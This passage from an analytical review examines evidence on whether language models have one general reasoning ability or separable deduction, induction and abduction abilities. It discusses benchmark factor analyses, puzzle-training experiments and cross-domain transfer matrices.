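Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. Their data therefore also contain a strong general dimension. Other analysts would describe much the same pattern as one general factor with some clusters left over.

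The choice of tests explains part of the remaining difference. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor comes from four tasks that measure how well a model predicts or judges ordinary sentences. Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at such prediction and better at reasoning tasks. In their sample, instruction training correlated at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and at 0.44 with the reasoning factor. Haznitrama and colleagues used no such tests, so they could not have found a factor for them. The sample of models also matters, because a small advantage in programming is easier to see among seven similar models than in a mixture of very weak and very strong ones, where differences in overall strength dominate.

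### Thomson's counterexample

Positive correlations don't require any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman in 1916, and his sampling theory applies just as well to language models. Suppose that solving problems depends on 1,000 small elements, such as knowing a certain theorem or keeping track of a minus sign. A model may be strong or weak in each, and its strength in one has no relation to its strength in any other. A test draws on 600 of these elements at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in them. A second test draws on another random 600. On average, the two tests have

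600 × 600 / 1,000 = 360

elements in common. If the strength of each element has variance v across models, the covariance of the two scores is 360v and the variance of each score is 600v. The correlation is then

r = 360v / 600v = 0.6.

The overlap will vary a little by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests will correlate between 0.57 and 0.63. A factor analysis of ten such tests would find one factor with a loading of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) on every test, explaining 60% of the variance. If each test drew on three quarters of the elements instead, the factor would explain 75%, the same share as in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues. But this example contains no general ability, because strengthening one element does not strengthen the other 999.

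The example requires tests to overlap heavily in the elements they use. Tests that each drew on a random tenth of the elements would correlate at only 0.1. Narrow tricks that each help with one kind of problem could not produce correlations of 0.7 by sampling alone. Either most tests use most of the elements, in which case the elements are not very task-specific, or something else makes strengths rise and fall together.

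Clusters of tests are no more reliable as evidence for meta-abilities. The 1,000 elements could be split into two halves, with each deduction test drawing on 400 elements from the first half and 200 from the second, and each induction test doing the reverse. Two deduction tests would then share 400 elements on average and correlate at 0.67, while a deduction test and an induction test would share 320 and correlate at 0.53. An analyst would find a general factor and two smaller ones, and could reasonably label the smaller ones deduction and induction, even though the elements are all independent of one another. The claim about meta-abilities requires the elements behind a cluster to improve or fail together, and correlations cannot show whether they would.

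### What remains after removing the general factor

Tests of the same meta-ability should still correlate after the general factor is removed. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on his five tests and correlated the remainders. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Most other pairs correlated negatively, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster, and interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs between skills.

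The negative correlations Krakauer found are mostly an artefact of subtracting the first component. His five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its general level on one test must be below it on others. With five tests of similar remaining variance, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found. His results are therefore little evidence that skill in programming makes a model worse at science.

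The positive pairs cut across subjects. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics but fall into different clusters, which fits poorly with the idea of one ability per domain. The cluster containing MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) could reflect a shared ability to sustain long chains of inference. It could also reflect difficulty, since these two tests are harder than GSM8K and HumanEval. The cluster is also unstable. When Krakauer removed the general component separately in each period, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the first period and 0.13 in the second. The negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed. He takes this as a sign of real computational differences inside the models, but a lasting difference in the difficulty of the two tests would produce the same result.

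### Size, data and other common causes

In Ilić and Gignac's sample the general factor correlated at 0.54 with model size, measured by the number of parameters (another word for weights). The relation was steep up to about 10 billion parameters and flatter beyond. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, so if size affects scores only through that factor, it correlates with a typical test at about 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.44. Holding size constant would then lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to

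(0.73 − 0.44²) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.67.

On this estimate, parameter count explains only a small part of the general factor. Kearns reached a different conclusion using other tests from the same public leaderboard, the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In his "structured capabilities" model, size affects several capabilities, which determine the scores apart from measurement error. Once he included size this way, the dominant factor, which had looked like a stand-in for size, disappeared. His model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis by indices that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach of Ruan and colleagues, who summarised the scores of 77 language models by principal components and used these to predict performance on new tasks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance.

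Kearns's result makes the general factor less convincing as a separate ability, but it doesn't rule one out. If larger models have more of some general ability, a factor that measures it will also rise with size. Size also doesn't capture everything developers put into a model, since two models with seven billion weights can differ greatly in how long they trained and how well their developers selected the text.

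Training data raises a similar problem. Developers who collect more and better text usually improve their models' scores in mathematics, law and programming together, which makes those scores correlate across models. Identical data would not do this, since a correlation needs differences between models. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and may train on similar problems for all of them. Removing the time trend doesn't eliminate these effects, because developers differ in their resources at any given date. Separating these effects would require training models on deliberately different mixtures of data.

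### Related models, ceilings and similar tests

Many public models are slightly altered copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates by clustering and by dropping models with similar names and equal size. Their results were nearly the same in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reasonable evidence that simple copies did not inflate the correlations. However, two models derived from the same original could both remain if their names were quite different. If the 591 models represented only ten independent families, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.73 would widen from 0.69–0.77 to about 0.19–0.93. There might well still be a general factor, but we would know much less about its strength.

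Ceiling effects instead weaken the correlations between tests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 95% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. If the true scores of the best models differ by no more than that, half of the variation between them is noise, and among them GSM8K can correlate with another test at no more than about 0.7. Very hard tests have the same problem with low scores. Half of Ilić and Gignac's models scored below 9% on GSM8K, so its correlations depended mainly on the better half. Floors and ceilings cannot explain why general factors are so strong, but they can make a general factor appear to weaken over time and can separate easy tests from hard ones.

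The choice of tests raises a more serious objection. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from one multiple-choice collection, MMLU, and three composites of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same scoring format correlate more highly, so the shared format may have raised these correlations. Ilić and Gignac concede that their tests were fairly similar, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Haznitrama and colleagues still found one factor with a more varied set of ten benchmarks.

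Less conventional tests may not fall under the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also tested up to ten models on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning that involves completing a grid of shapes. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial. Poor vision could also have hidden good reasoning, since the models generally did worse with pictures than with text. Even so, a factor is general only across the kinds of test in the analysis.

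### From differences between models to the inside of one

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better stereos, but no single part produces both. Similarly, deduction and induction could depend on entirely separate circuits in every model, and scores on the two could still correlate almost perfectly across models because developers with more money improve both.

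Factor analysis can also miss a meta-ability that exists. Suppose every model in a sample applies "if A then B" rules equally well, using one circuit for all subjects. Disabling that circuit would damage performance in logic, law and mathematics, so applying such rules would be a good candidate for a meta-ability. But because the models do not differ in this ability, it would contribute nothing to the correlations that factor analysis relies on.

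Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) draw a related distinction between generality and realism in *On the Measure of a Model*. A model's generality is its average performance over a wide range of tasks, and measuring it requires no assumptions about its cause. Realism adds the claim that performance on every task derives from a hidden trait. They argue that evaluation needs only generality. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a model, but the dispute over meta-abilities is about the hidden structure, and a high average score is compatible with all four accounts of it.

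The correlations count somewhat against these accounts. If each subject had its own ability and nothing else connected them, models that excelled in science would not so regularly excel in programming, even among models of similar date. Differences in model size, training data or developers' resources could credibly explain this pattern without a shared ability. There is much less evidence on deduction, induction and abduction. None of the 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study was labelled abduction, only two were labelled deduction, and the other studies sorted their tests by subject or by categories from human psychology. To look for these three abilities in benchmark scores, researchers would need several tests of each type of inference in each of several subjects, all with the same format and similar difficulty. Even if the scores clearly separated into three factors, that would only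 show that models differ in three ways, which could result from three separate habits in how developers collect data.

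## Training deduction, induction and abduction separately

A training experiment can show whether improving a model's deduction also improves its science or programming, which correlations between benchmarks cannot. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model, one on a deduction puzzle, one on an induction puzzle and one on an abduction puzzle. They then tested all three in mathematics, programming and science, using tests that were not part of the training. All three improved on average, although it is harder to say which abilities were responsible.

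### The three puzzles

A program generates every puzzle and checks every answer. The deduction puzzle is a satisfiability problem, in which the model has to find truth values for some letters that make several formulas true at once. One of the easiest examples has four formulas:

- A or not-C
- exactly one of C and A
- exactly one of not-C and not-D
- not-A if and only if not-B

If C were true, the second formula would make A false, and the first would fail. So C must be false and A true. Since C is false, the third formula requires D to be true, and since A is true, the fourth requires B to be true. Harder versions add letters and nest the formulas more deeply.

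In the induction puzzle, the model fills in a missing term of a number sequence. In 1, −1, 2, 0, ?, for example, the steps are −2, +3 and −2, so the next step is +3 and the answer is 3. The program builds each sequence by repeating a cycle of up to seven additions, subtractions and multiplications.

In the abduction puzzle, the model is given some rules, some facts and a goal, and must decide whether the facts can establish the goal. In a simplified version, the rules are "P and Q give G", "R gives Q" and "S gives T", the facts are P and R, and the goal is G. A solver working backwards from G needs P and Q. P is a fact, and Q follows from R, which is also a fact, so the goal is reachable. Hu and colleagues add many irrelevant rules like "S gives T", which slow down reasoning forwards from the facts but hardly affect reasoning backwards from the goal.

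The deduction and abduction labels do not fit these puzzles very well and could almost be swapped. In the H, R, O scheme, deduction starts from rules and a hypothesis, and Hu and colleagues describe the truth assignment in a satisfiability problem as the hypothesis. But the model is not given an assignment. It receives the formulas (R) and the requirement that they all be true (O), and has to find H, which the scheme classifies as abduction. In the simplified abduction puzzle above, the solver has to determine what follows from given rules and facts. The answer is certain even if the solver works backwards, so this is deduction.

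The abduction puzzle also has a shortcut. In each of the three graded examples that Hu and colleagues print, the one reachable goal is already in the list of known facts, and no rule leads to either of the other two goals, so a model could answer all three by checking the list. In the induction puzzle, solvers are rewarded for finding only one family of rules. One example is the sequence 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, where the intended answer is 25 because the steps alternate between +4 and +2. A solver who noticed that every number after 1 is prime would answer 29 and get no reward.

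### Rewards, specialists and the merge

The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, general-purpose open models with about 7 and 32 billion weights. Each 7B specialist was trained on 400 puzzles and each 32B specialist on 4,000, from easy to hard. Training used reinforcement learning, with the model generating four answers to each puzzle. An answer earned +1 if its reasoning and result were between the required markers, and −1 otherwise. A correct result earned another +2, and a missing or unreadable one −2. An earlier preprint by Hu and colleagues names a different algorithm for this stage but reports identical scores, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

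They then combined the three specialists into one model by adding up their weights:

Θ = 1.0 Θ_d + 0.2 Θ_i + 0.1 Θ_a

Here Θ_d, Θ_i and Θ_a are the weights of the deduction, induction and abduction specialists. The coefficients add up to 1.3, which taken literally would enlarge every weight by about 30%. Presumably the merging software divides by the total first, and the proportions become 77%, 15% and 8%. All three specialists started from the same weights Θ₀, so the formula is then equivalent to

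Θ = Θ₀ + 0.77 Δ_d + 0.15 Δ_i + 0.08 Δ_a,

where each Δ is the change that one specialist's training made. The merged model is therefore mostly the deduction specialist.

In the last stage, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the merged model on mathematics problems, and trained the original model the same way for comparison. The table gives average percentages correct. Five of the seven tests are in mathematics, and the other two are LiveCodeBench for programming and GPQA for science.

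| Model | 7B: mathematics | 7B: science | 7B: all seven | 32B: mathematics | 32B: science | 32B: all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 27.2 | 35.3 | 46.9 | 38.0 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 39.9 | 31.5 | 36.7 | 51.2 | 38.6 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 39.8 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 39.4 | 31.9 | 36.5 | 49.3 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 41.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
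| Original, then mathematics training | 41.2 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Merged, then mathematics training | 43.0 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 48.8 |

Each specialist beat the original model at both sizes, by 1.2 to 1.7 points at 7B and 2.0 to 3.5 at 32B. Notably, training on a few hundred logic or number puzzles helped with competition mathematics. But if the three abilities were separate and useful, the merged model should beat every specialist. At 7B it beat the best one by 0.8 points, but at 32B it only matched the deduction specialist.

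Even that small lead is probably an overestimate, because Hu and colleagues chose the coefficients by comparing six mixtures of the 7B specialists on four of the same seven tests. Picking the best of several mixtures on a test usually inflates its score on that test. Across those four tests, the original model averaged 39.2 and the chosen mixture 41.1. Equal parts of the three specialists averaged 38.9, slightly below the original model, and three more elaborate ways of merging averaged between 36.0 and 38.6. The 32B model apparently used the coefficients chosen at 7B, which may be why its lead disappeared.

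The mathematics stage gives better evidence for combining the specialists. On the same four tests, mathematics training brought the original 7B model to 41.7 and the single specialists to between 41.6 and 42.1, so training on one kind of puzzle first made little difference. The merged model reached 43.5. But averaging may help for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging several fine-tuned copies of a model improved accuracy. Merging three deduction specialists trained from different random starting points would show whether the mixture of abilities matters.

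They also claim that the benefit grows with model size. This is true if one compares the final models with the original ones, which had no mathematics training. The gains in mathematics are then 4.2 points at 7B and 5.4 at 32B. Compared with models that had the same mathematics training, the gains are 1.8 and 2.0. Giving both models this training cut the merged model's lead over the original at 32B from 4.4 points to 2.0.

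### Other explanations for the gains

The abstract's headline improvement of more than 10% does not belong to any single model. It comes from an "oracle ensemble", which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the three specialists solves it. This raises the mathematics average from 38.8 to 49.9 at 7B and from 46.9 to 57.7 at 32B. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the three abilities complement each other. But three attempts usually beat one even when the same model makes all of them. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is

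1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The natural comparison would be three varied attempts by the original model or by one specialist, and Hu and colleagues report neither.

A larger gap is the lack of a control for reinforcement learning in general, such as a run that rewards only format or uses a task that involves no inference. The closest comparison in the study is the original 7B model after mathematics training, which matched the merged model's overall average (37.8) and nearly matched its science score (33.0 compared with 33.5) without training on any of the puzzles. Science accounts for more than a third of the merged model's total gain at 7B. The original model's science score of 27.2 was close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so learning to finish with a readable answer might explain part of the rise. The comparison shows that the gain in science didn't depend on practising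 these particular puzzles, but it doesn't refute shared abilities, because mathematics may exercise deduction too.

*Checking the Checkers* reports gains from random rewards on MATH-500, one of the five mathematics tests, in a relative of the models that Hu and colleagues trained, so those gains matter here too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports contamination as the main explanation. In its experiments on RandomCalculation, a new set of generated calculations, correct rewards still worked, but random or incorrect ones produced at most marginal and unstable gains. The problem may be smaller for Hu and colleagues because they used genuine rewards and general-purpose models, but newly written test problems would have been safer.

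The published version adds two controls but gives no numbers for either. The first trained a single model on all three puzzles, which worked poorly. When the puzzles came one after another, training became unstable on reaching abduction, and when they were mixed together, rewards soon stopped rising. The second control trained models by imitation. Imitating only the correct answers could hurt performance on other tasks, while imitating full solutions helped, but less than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues conclude that extra puzzle data does not explain their gains. That is reasonable, but the controls do not show whether reinforcement learning on an unrelated task would have done as well.

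An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, suggests an effect common to all three puzzles. The average over seven tests rose from 21.9 to 33.4 after deduction training, 32.4 after induction and 32.0 after abduction. The puzzles are rather different, but their gains were within 1.4 points of one another, as we would expect if the base model mainly learned to work through a problem and state its result clearly. The similar gains would also fit a single general reasoning ability. Evidence for three abilities would require tests sorted by kind of inference. Hu and colleagues do not provide these or report how each specialist model did on the other two puzzles.

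### Counting inferences in the written reasoning

Hu and colleagues also used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract sentences showing each of the three kinds of inference from the models' responses. The share of responses with deductive behaviour rose from 24.3% in the original model to 29.4% in the deduction specialist, and the share with inductive behaviour rose from 10.2% to 13.1% in the induction specialist. Abduction was so rare that they give counts instead, which rose from 9 in the original model to 26 in the abduction specialist. The merged model had 28.3% for deduction, 14.0% for induction and a count of 18 for abduction.

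These increases are weak evidence that the specialists acquired different abilities, because the instructions to o4-mini define overlapping categories. They define deduction as proposing a hypothesis or checking and correcting a result, with "Assume ..., then ..." as a typical pattern. The patterns for abduction include testing a hypothesis, finding a contradiction and revising it, which could count as either. The signals for induction include "therefore", "thus" and "hence", which are at least as common in deductions. The comparison also covers only the behaviour that each specialist practised, so it would not show if the deduction specialist had started to write more inductive sentences too, perhaps because its answers had grown longer.

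### A second experiment with repaired puzzles

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, reused the puzzles but trained deduction, induction and abduction separately and measured how training each one affected the other two. They kept the induction puzzle unchanged and combined the separate formulas of each deduction puzzle into one. They rebuilt the abduction puzzle because the original did not make clear whether the "known" letters were true, and because a model could answer it by checking only whether a goal appeared in the rules. Their version hides the truth values of the known letters, and the model has to find values that would make a reachable goal true.

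This is closer to abduction, since the model now infers assumptions, but it also makes the puzzle more like the deduction puzzle. In both, the model now has to find truth values that satisfy some logical formulas and give them in the same answer format. The new answer key may also be too lenient. In the one solved example, the goal B follows only from the rule "M or L gives B", yet the key numbers its solutions up to eight, which is every possible assignment to the three letters involved. In two of those eight, M and L are both false, so the rule does not give B.

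Instead of rewarding a model's own answers, Cao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Two larger teachers, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, wrote solutions, and two students, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate them. Each student trained on deduction, induction, abduction or a mixture, in four ways:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them.
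- Up-scaling inserts 12 new layers and trains only those.
- Upcycling adds a second MLP to every other layer, along with a small router that chooses between the two.

There are 64 trained models, one for each combination of two students, two teachers, four kinds of training data and four methods. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored each answer by comparing it with the correct one. It could accept a right answer in the wrong format, which reduces the effect of formatting on the scores.

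The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction tests, 55% of the induction tests and 16% of the abduction tests, while the Qwen teacher solved 82%, 81% and 74%. Cao and colleagues removed only very short responses, because automatically checking the logic of a written solution is still an open problem. Most of the deductive and abductive solutions that students copied from the Llama teacher were therefore probably wrong. Any benefit from them is hard to attribute to learning valid inference, although a failed solution can still demonstrate useful habits, such as checking cases in order.

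### Transfer from one puzzle to another

Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor" of reasoning ability. Each kind of puzzle was used alone in 16 training runs. By their count, gains in deduction carried over in 12 of the deduction runs, and gains in induction carried over in 7 of the induction runs. Training on abduction improved deduction in only 4 runs and induction in 5.

These counts do not all measure the same thing. In the full results, deduction training improved deduction in 12 runs, and in 11 of those it also improved at least one other puzzle. Induction training improved induction in 11 runs and at least one other puzzle in 10 of those. Abduction training improved abduction in 11 runs and at least one other puzzle in 7 of those. Counted the same way, deduction and induction transfer about equally often, and abduction less often.

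Counts also don't show how large the changes are. The next table gives each student's average change in percentage points over its eight runs with each kind of puzzle, calculated from the published scores.

| Training puzzle | Llama: deduction | Llama: induction | Llama: abduction | Qwen: deduction | Qwen: induction | Qwen: abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | +29.9 | +3.7 | +4.2 | −15.5 | −2.2 | −10.7 |
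| Induction | +6.4 | +31.2 | +5.2 | −19.3 | −6.2 | −18.7 |
| Abduction | +10.5 | +0.6 | +21.5 | −20.9 | −1.8 | −8.3 |

In the Llama student, the largest transfer is from abduction to deduction, the opposite of what "universal donor" suggests. With the Qwen teacher alone, this transfer averages 22 points. A plausible reason is that the two puzzles are similar after the repair. Deduction training raised the student's abduction score in all eight runs, but the average gain was about four more correct answers out of 100, from a starting score of 1.7%.

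The Qwen student started from much higher scores (80%, 67% and 35%), and its average fell in every column. Most of the decline came from training on the Llama teacher's solutions, which lowered 43 of the student's 48 puzzle scores, including those after mixed training. With the Qwen teacher, deduction training raised deduction scores under all four methods, reaching 92% with upcycling, but raised scores on the other puzzles under only some methods. Deduction training lowered scores on the other puzzles less than induction training did, which gives some support to the claimed asymmetry in this student.

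The Llama student improved far more on each kind of puzzle after training on that kind than after training on either of the others. This could mean that the puzzles draw on largely separate abilities, but the student would show the same pattern if it had learned a narrow procedure for each kind of puzzle.

### Results on realistic tests

Cao and colleagues then used five tests in ordinary language. True Detective consists of multiple-choice detective puzzles. The task in αNLI is to find the most probable explanation of a situation, and in WinoWhy it is to judge whether a given reason for interpreting an ambiguous sentence is good. FOLIO involves deciding whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises, and RECV involves deciding whether claims from Twitter and Wikipedia are true. The next table shows the best five-test average from any of the four training methods.

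| Student and teacher | Untrained | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama student, Llama teacher | 55.4 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama student, Qwen teacher | 55.4 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen student, Llama teacher | 68.4 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen student, Qwen teacher | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 68.8 |

With the Llama teacher, both students did best after deduction training, then induction, then abduction, and worst after the mixture. Cao and colleagues suggest that realistic problems have less structure than puzzles, so a mixture dilutes the strong habits that training on a single kind of inference builds. With the Qwen teacher, the mixture was second best for the Llama student and third for the Qwen student, behind deduction and induction. So whether mixed training does worse depends on which model wrote the solutions.

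Picking the best of four methods also makes the training look more reliable than it was. Only 30 of the 64 trained models (21 Llama and 9 Qwen) had a higher realistic average than the student they started from. The abstract reports gains of up to 14.60 points, but that figure is for a single test, WinoWhy, in a Llama student trained on abduction.

Cao and colleagues note that the Llama teacher produced the best realistic averages, 58.7 and 70.1, even though it was much weaker at the puzzles. They suggest that students learn better from a teacher of the same model family because its style is closer to their own. Style could well matter for the Llama student, since the Qwen teacher's solutions were longer, nearly five times as long for abduction, and contained tables, repeated formulas and stray markers left over from its training to use software tools.

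The table contains higher averages for both students with the Qwen teacher (59.2 and 71.0), which makes the puzzle smaller. For deduction and induction, each student's best average came from its own family's teacher, but this pattern reverses for abduction and for the mixture. The pattern is clearest after deduction training, where the Llama student's best average was 3.9 points higher with the Llama teacher than with the Qwen teacher. But WinoWhy contributed 18.5 of the 19.6 points in that gap when summed over the five tests, and the differences on the other four tests nearly cancelled out.

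WinoWhy was also very sensitive to the training method. Llama students that had learned deduction from the same Llama teacher scored 58.9% with up-scaling and 20.9% with upcycling. Guessing between "good reason" and "bad reason" should give about 50%, so 20.9% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Differences between averages that include such scores may partly reflect how often training broke the model's ability to answer.

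These tests allow a rough check of whether practising one kind of inference helps most on tests that need it, and they show no consistent match. FOLIO mainly requires deduction, but the Llama student scored highest on it after abduction training (63.1%, compared with 59.6% after deduction training). On αNLI, which asks for explanations, induction training beat abduction training in both students. Cao and colleagues call a similar result on True Detective the "abduction paradox", but it appears only with some teachers. The highest True Detective score of any trained model, 47.8%, came from a Qwen student that had practised abduction with the Llama teacher.

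### One puzzle cannot stand for an ability

Together, the two studies make it fairly plausible that training on abstract puzzles can help with quite different material. They do not establish three separable abilities, and better controls alone would not have been enough to do so. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, each kind of inference is represented by a single task, so the effect of practising deduction can't be separated from the effect of practising satisfiability problems. Similarly, someone who does sudoku every day may become more patient, better at keeping track of possibilities, or just better at sudoku, and we would need other tasks to tell which.

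The same problem affects negative results. Abduction looks like the weakest ability in both studies, and Hu and colleagues suggest that their puzzle or its reward may need improvement. A poorly designed puzzle would produce weak transfer even if abduction were a powerful general ability. In the original version, a model could earn much of the reward by looking for a letter in a list, and there is no reason this habit should help it diagnose a disease.

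A better design would train a model on several deduction tasks that look as different as possible, test it on new types of deduction task, and do the same for induction and abduction. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) partly does this for abduction. Its training mixture covers choosing between explanations, supplying missing facts and learning rules, and its 11 unseen tests range from clinical reasoning to debugging programs. Some of the tests are controls that don't require abduction. If scores on the controls rose as much as scores on the other tests, the training would have improved something broader than abduction. Because the design covers only abduction, it cannot show whether deduction and induction would behave as separate abilities.

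Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that there are exactly three meta-abilities. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on deduction, induction, abduction and analogy, and varies reasoning depth and problem complexity. The strongest positive links were between deduction and abduction and between induction and analogy, while deduction and induction were only weakly linked. This pattern would fit two broader abilities, perhaps one for applying given rules in either direction and one for finding patterns. But the tasks were again synthetic, and the paired tasks may simply resemble each other in form, as the repaired puzzles of Cao and colleagues do. Outside the range of depth and complexity covered in training, deduction, induction and analogy kept about 50 to 70% of their gains, but abduction got worse.

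Comparisons of existing models cannot yet settle whether different kinds of inference are separate abilities. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, found few experiments that tested the same model on more than one kind of inference under the same conditions. Among the experiments it could pair up, scores on abduction and induction showed no clear relation. The two abilities might be separate, or the tests might have differed in too many other ways to reveal a relation.

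## Transfer between subject domains after training

Hu and colleagues chose their training puzzles by the kind of inference they require. Other researchers train a model on one subject, such as mathematics, and test it on several. They often present the results as a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Each cell gives the gain over the model's score before this training, in percentage points. A row shows how widely training in one domain helps, and a column shows how easily scores in one domain rise.

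The accounts of reasoning predict different patterns. If training on domain i strengthens ability k by aᵢₖ, and test j depends on that ability to the degree bⱼₖ, the gain is roughly

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ.

If there is a single general ability, the sum has only one term. Some rows can then have larger gains than others, but the gains must be in the same proportions in every row. If each domain has its own ability, gains appear only on the diagonal, where the training and test domains match. Many small skills produce an irregular matrix. The invented figures below are gains in mathematics, science and logic, in that order.

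| Trained on | One general ability | One ability per domain | Many task skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12, 6, 3 | 12, 0, 0 | 12, 1, 7 |
| Science | 8, 4, 2 | 0, 10, 0 | −2, 10, 0 |
| Logic | 4, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 15 | 5, 0, 15 |

If there were one general ability, mathematics would always gain twice as much as science and four times as much as logic. A few meta-abilities would leave two or three terms in the sum. Subjects are a poor way to find these abilities, because mathematics and science both mix deduction with other kinds of inference. Three abilities can also exactly reproduce any matrix with three rows, so a small matrix can rule out a single ability but cannot establish how many there are.

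### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

*When Domains Interact* reports results for every pairing of training and test domain for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. Each copy of the model was trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one domain. The tests were MATH-500 for mathematics, GPQA for science, knights-and-knaves puzzles for logic, and a varied set of generated puzzles.

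| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

A single general ability can't fully explain these gains. Logic training raised logic scores three times as much as mathematics scores, while mathematics training raised logic scores only about a third as much. Strictly separate abilities for each domain can't explain the gains either, because mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whichever domain the model trained on.

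However, the gains in the mathematics and science columns may reflect little transfer of reasoning. Training with random rewards raised a related Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, so a model can gain about 20 points without learning anything about inference. On the four-option science test, the model began at 8 to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers contained no readable choice. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6% and logic training to 21.5%. Both scores are still below 25%, so the gains could come entirely from stating an answer in the right form. The copy trained on science practiced this format directly, since all its training problems were multiple-choice.

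Training in other domains transferred weakly to logic and puzzles, raising scores by at most 12.8 and 3.8 points respectively. Training on logic raised the logic score by 76.6 points, but the training and test problems were all knights-and-knaves puzzles, so this gain includes any learning specific to that kind of puzzle. The mathematics problems for training and testing came from different collections. If the logic test had used other forms of deduction, the gap between training on logic and training on other domains would probably have been smaller.

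### The order of training

In another experiment in *When Domains Interact*, the model trained on two domains in succession. These scores aren't comparable with those in the matrix, because mathematics training alone gives 82.8% in this experiment and 66.3% in the matrix. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered this by 12.9 points to 25.4%, about the level of guessing, while further training on logic or puzzles lowered it by only 0.8 points. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

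The copy may have lost some ability to reason about science, or only the habit of choosing one of the four options. But training on knights-and-knaves problems, which also aren't multiple-choice, did little damage, so format is probably not the whole explanation. If all subjects trained one general ability, we would not expect more practice to cause such a loss, unless it also overwrote something else needed for the test.

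Earlier training could also interfere with later learning. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% after logic training alone. Training on a mixture of the three subjects gave 95.4% on logic and 40.0% on science. That one model could learn all three suggests that the losses came from the order of training rather than a basic conflict between the domains. Order effects also make every transfer matrix harder to interpret, because a gain depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the two domains.

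### Predicting transfer from gradients

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, built a matrix covering six domains, which were mathematics, programming, logic, science, tables and simulation. Table problems are questions about tables of data, and simulation problems require working out a program's output, or which input produced a given output, without running the program. Training on 1,000 table problems raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while training on the same number of mathematics problems raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. It was also a weak source of transfer in *When Domains Interact*, although mathematics scores there rose after training on any domain.

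Training on a mixture of all six domains produced better results than training on any single domain, even on that domain's own problems. This suggests that the other subjects helped, but the mixture also contained six times as many problems, so part of the advantage may come from longer training.

Training a separate model for every row is expensive, so Yang and colleagues estimate transfer from gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss (a measure of error) fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After a small step of size η on domain i, the loss on domain j is approximately

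Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) ≈ Lⱼ(θ) − η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩,

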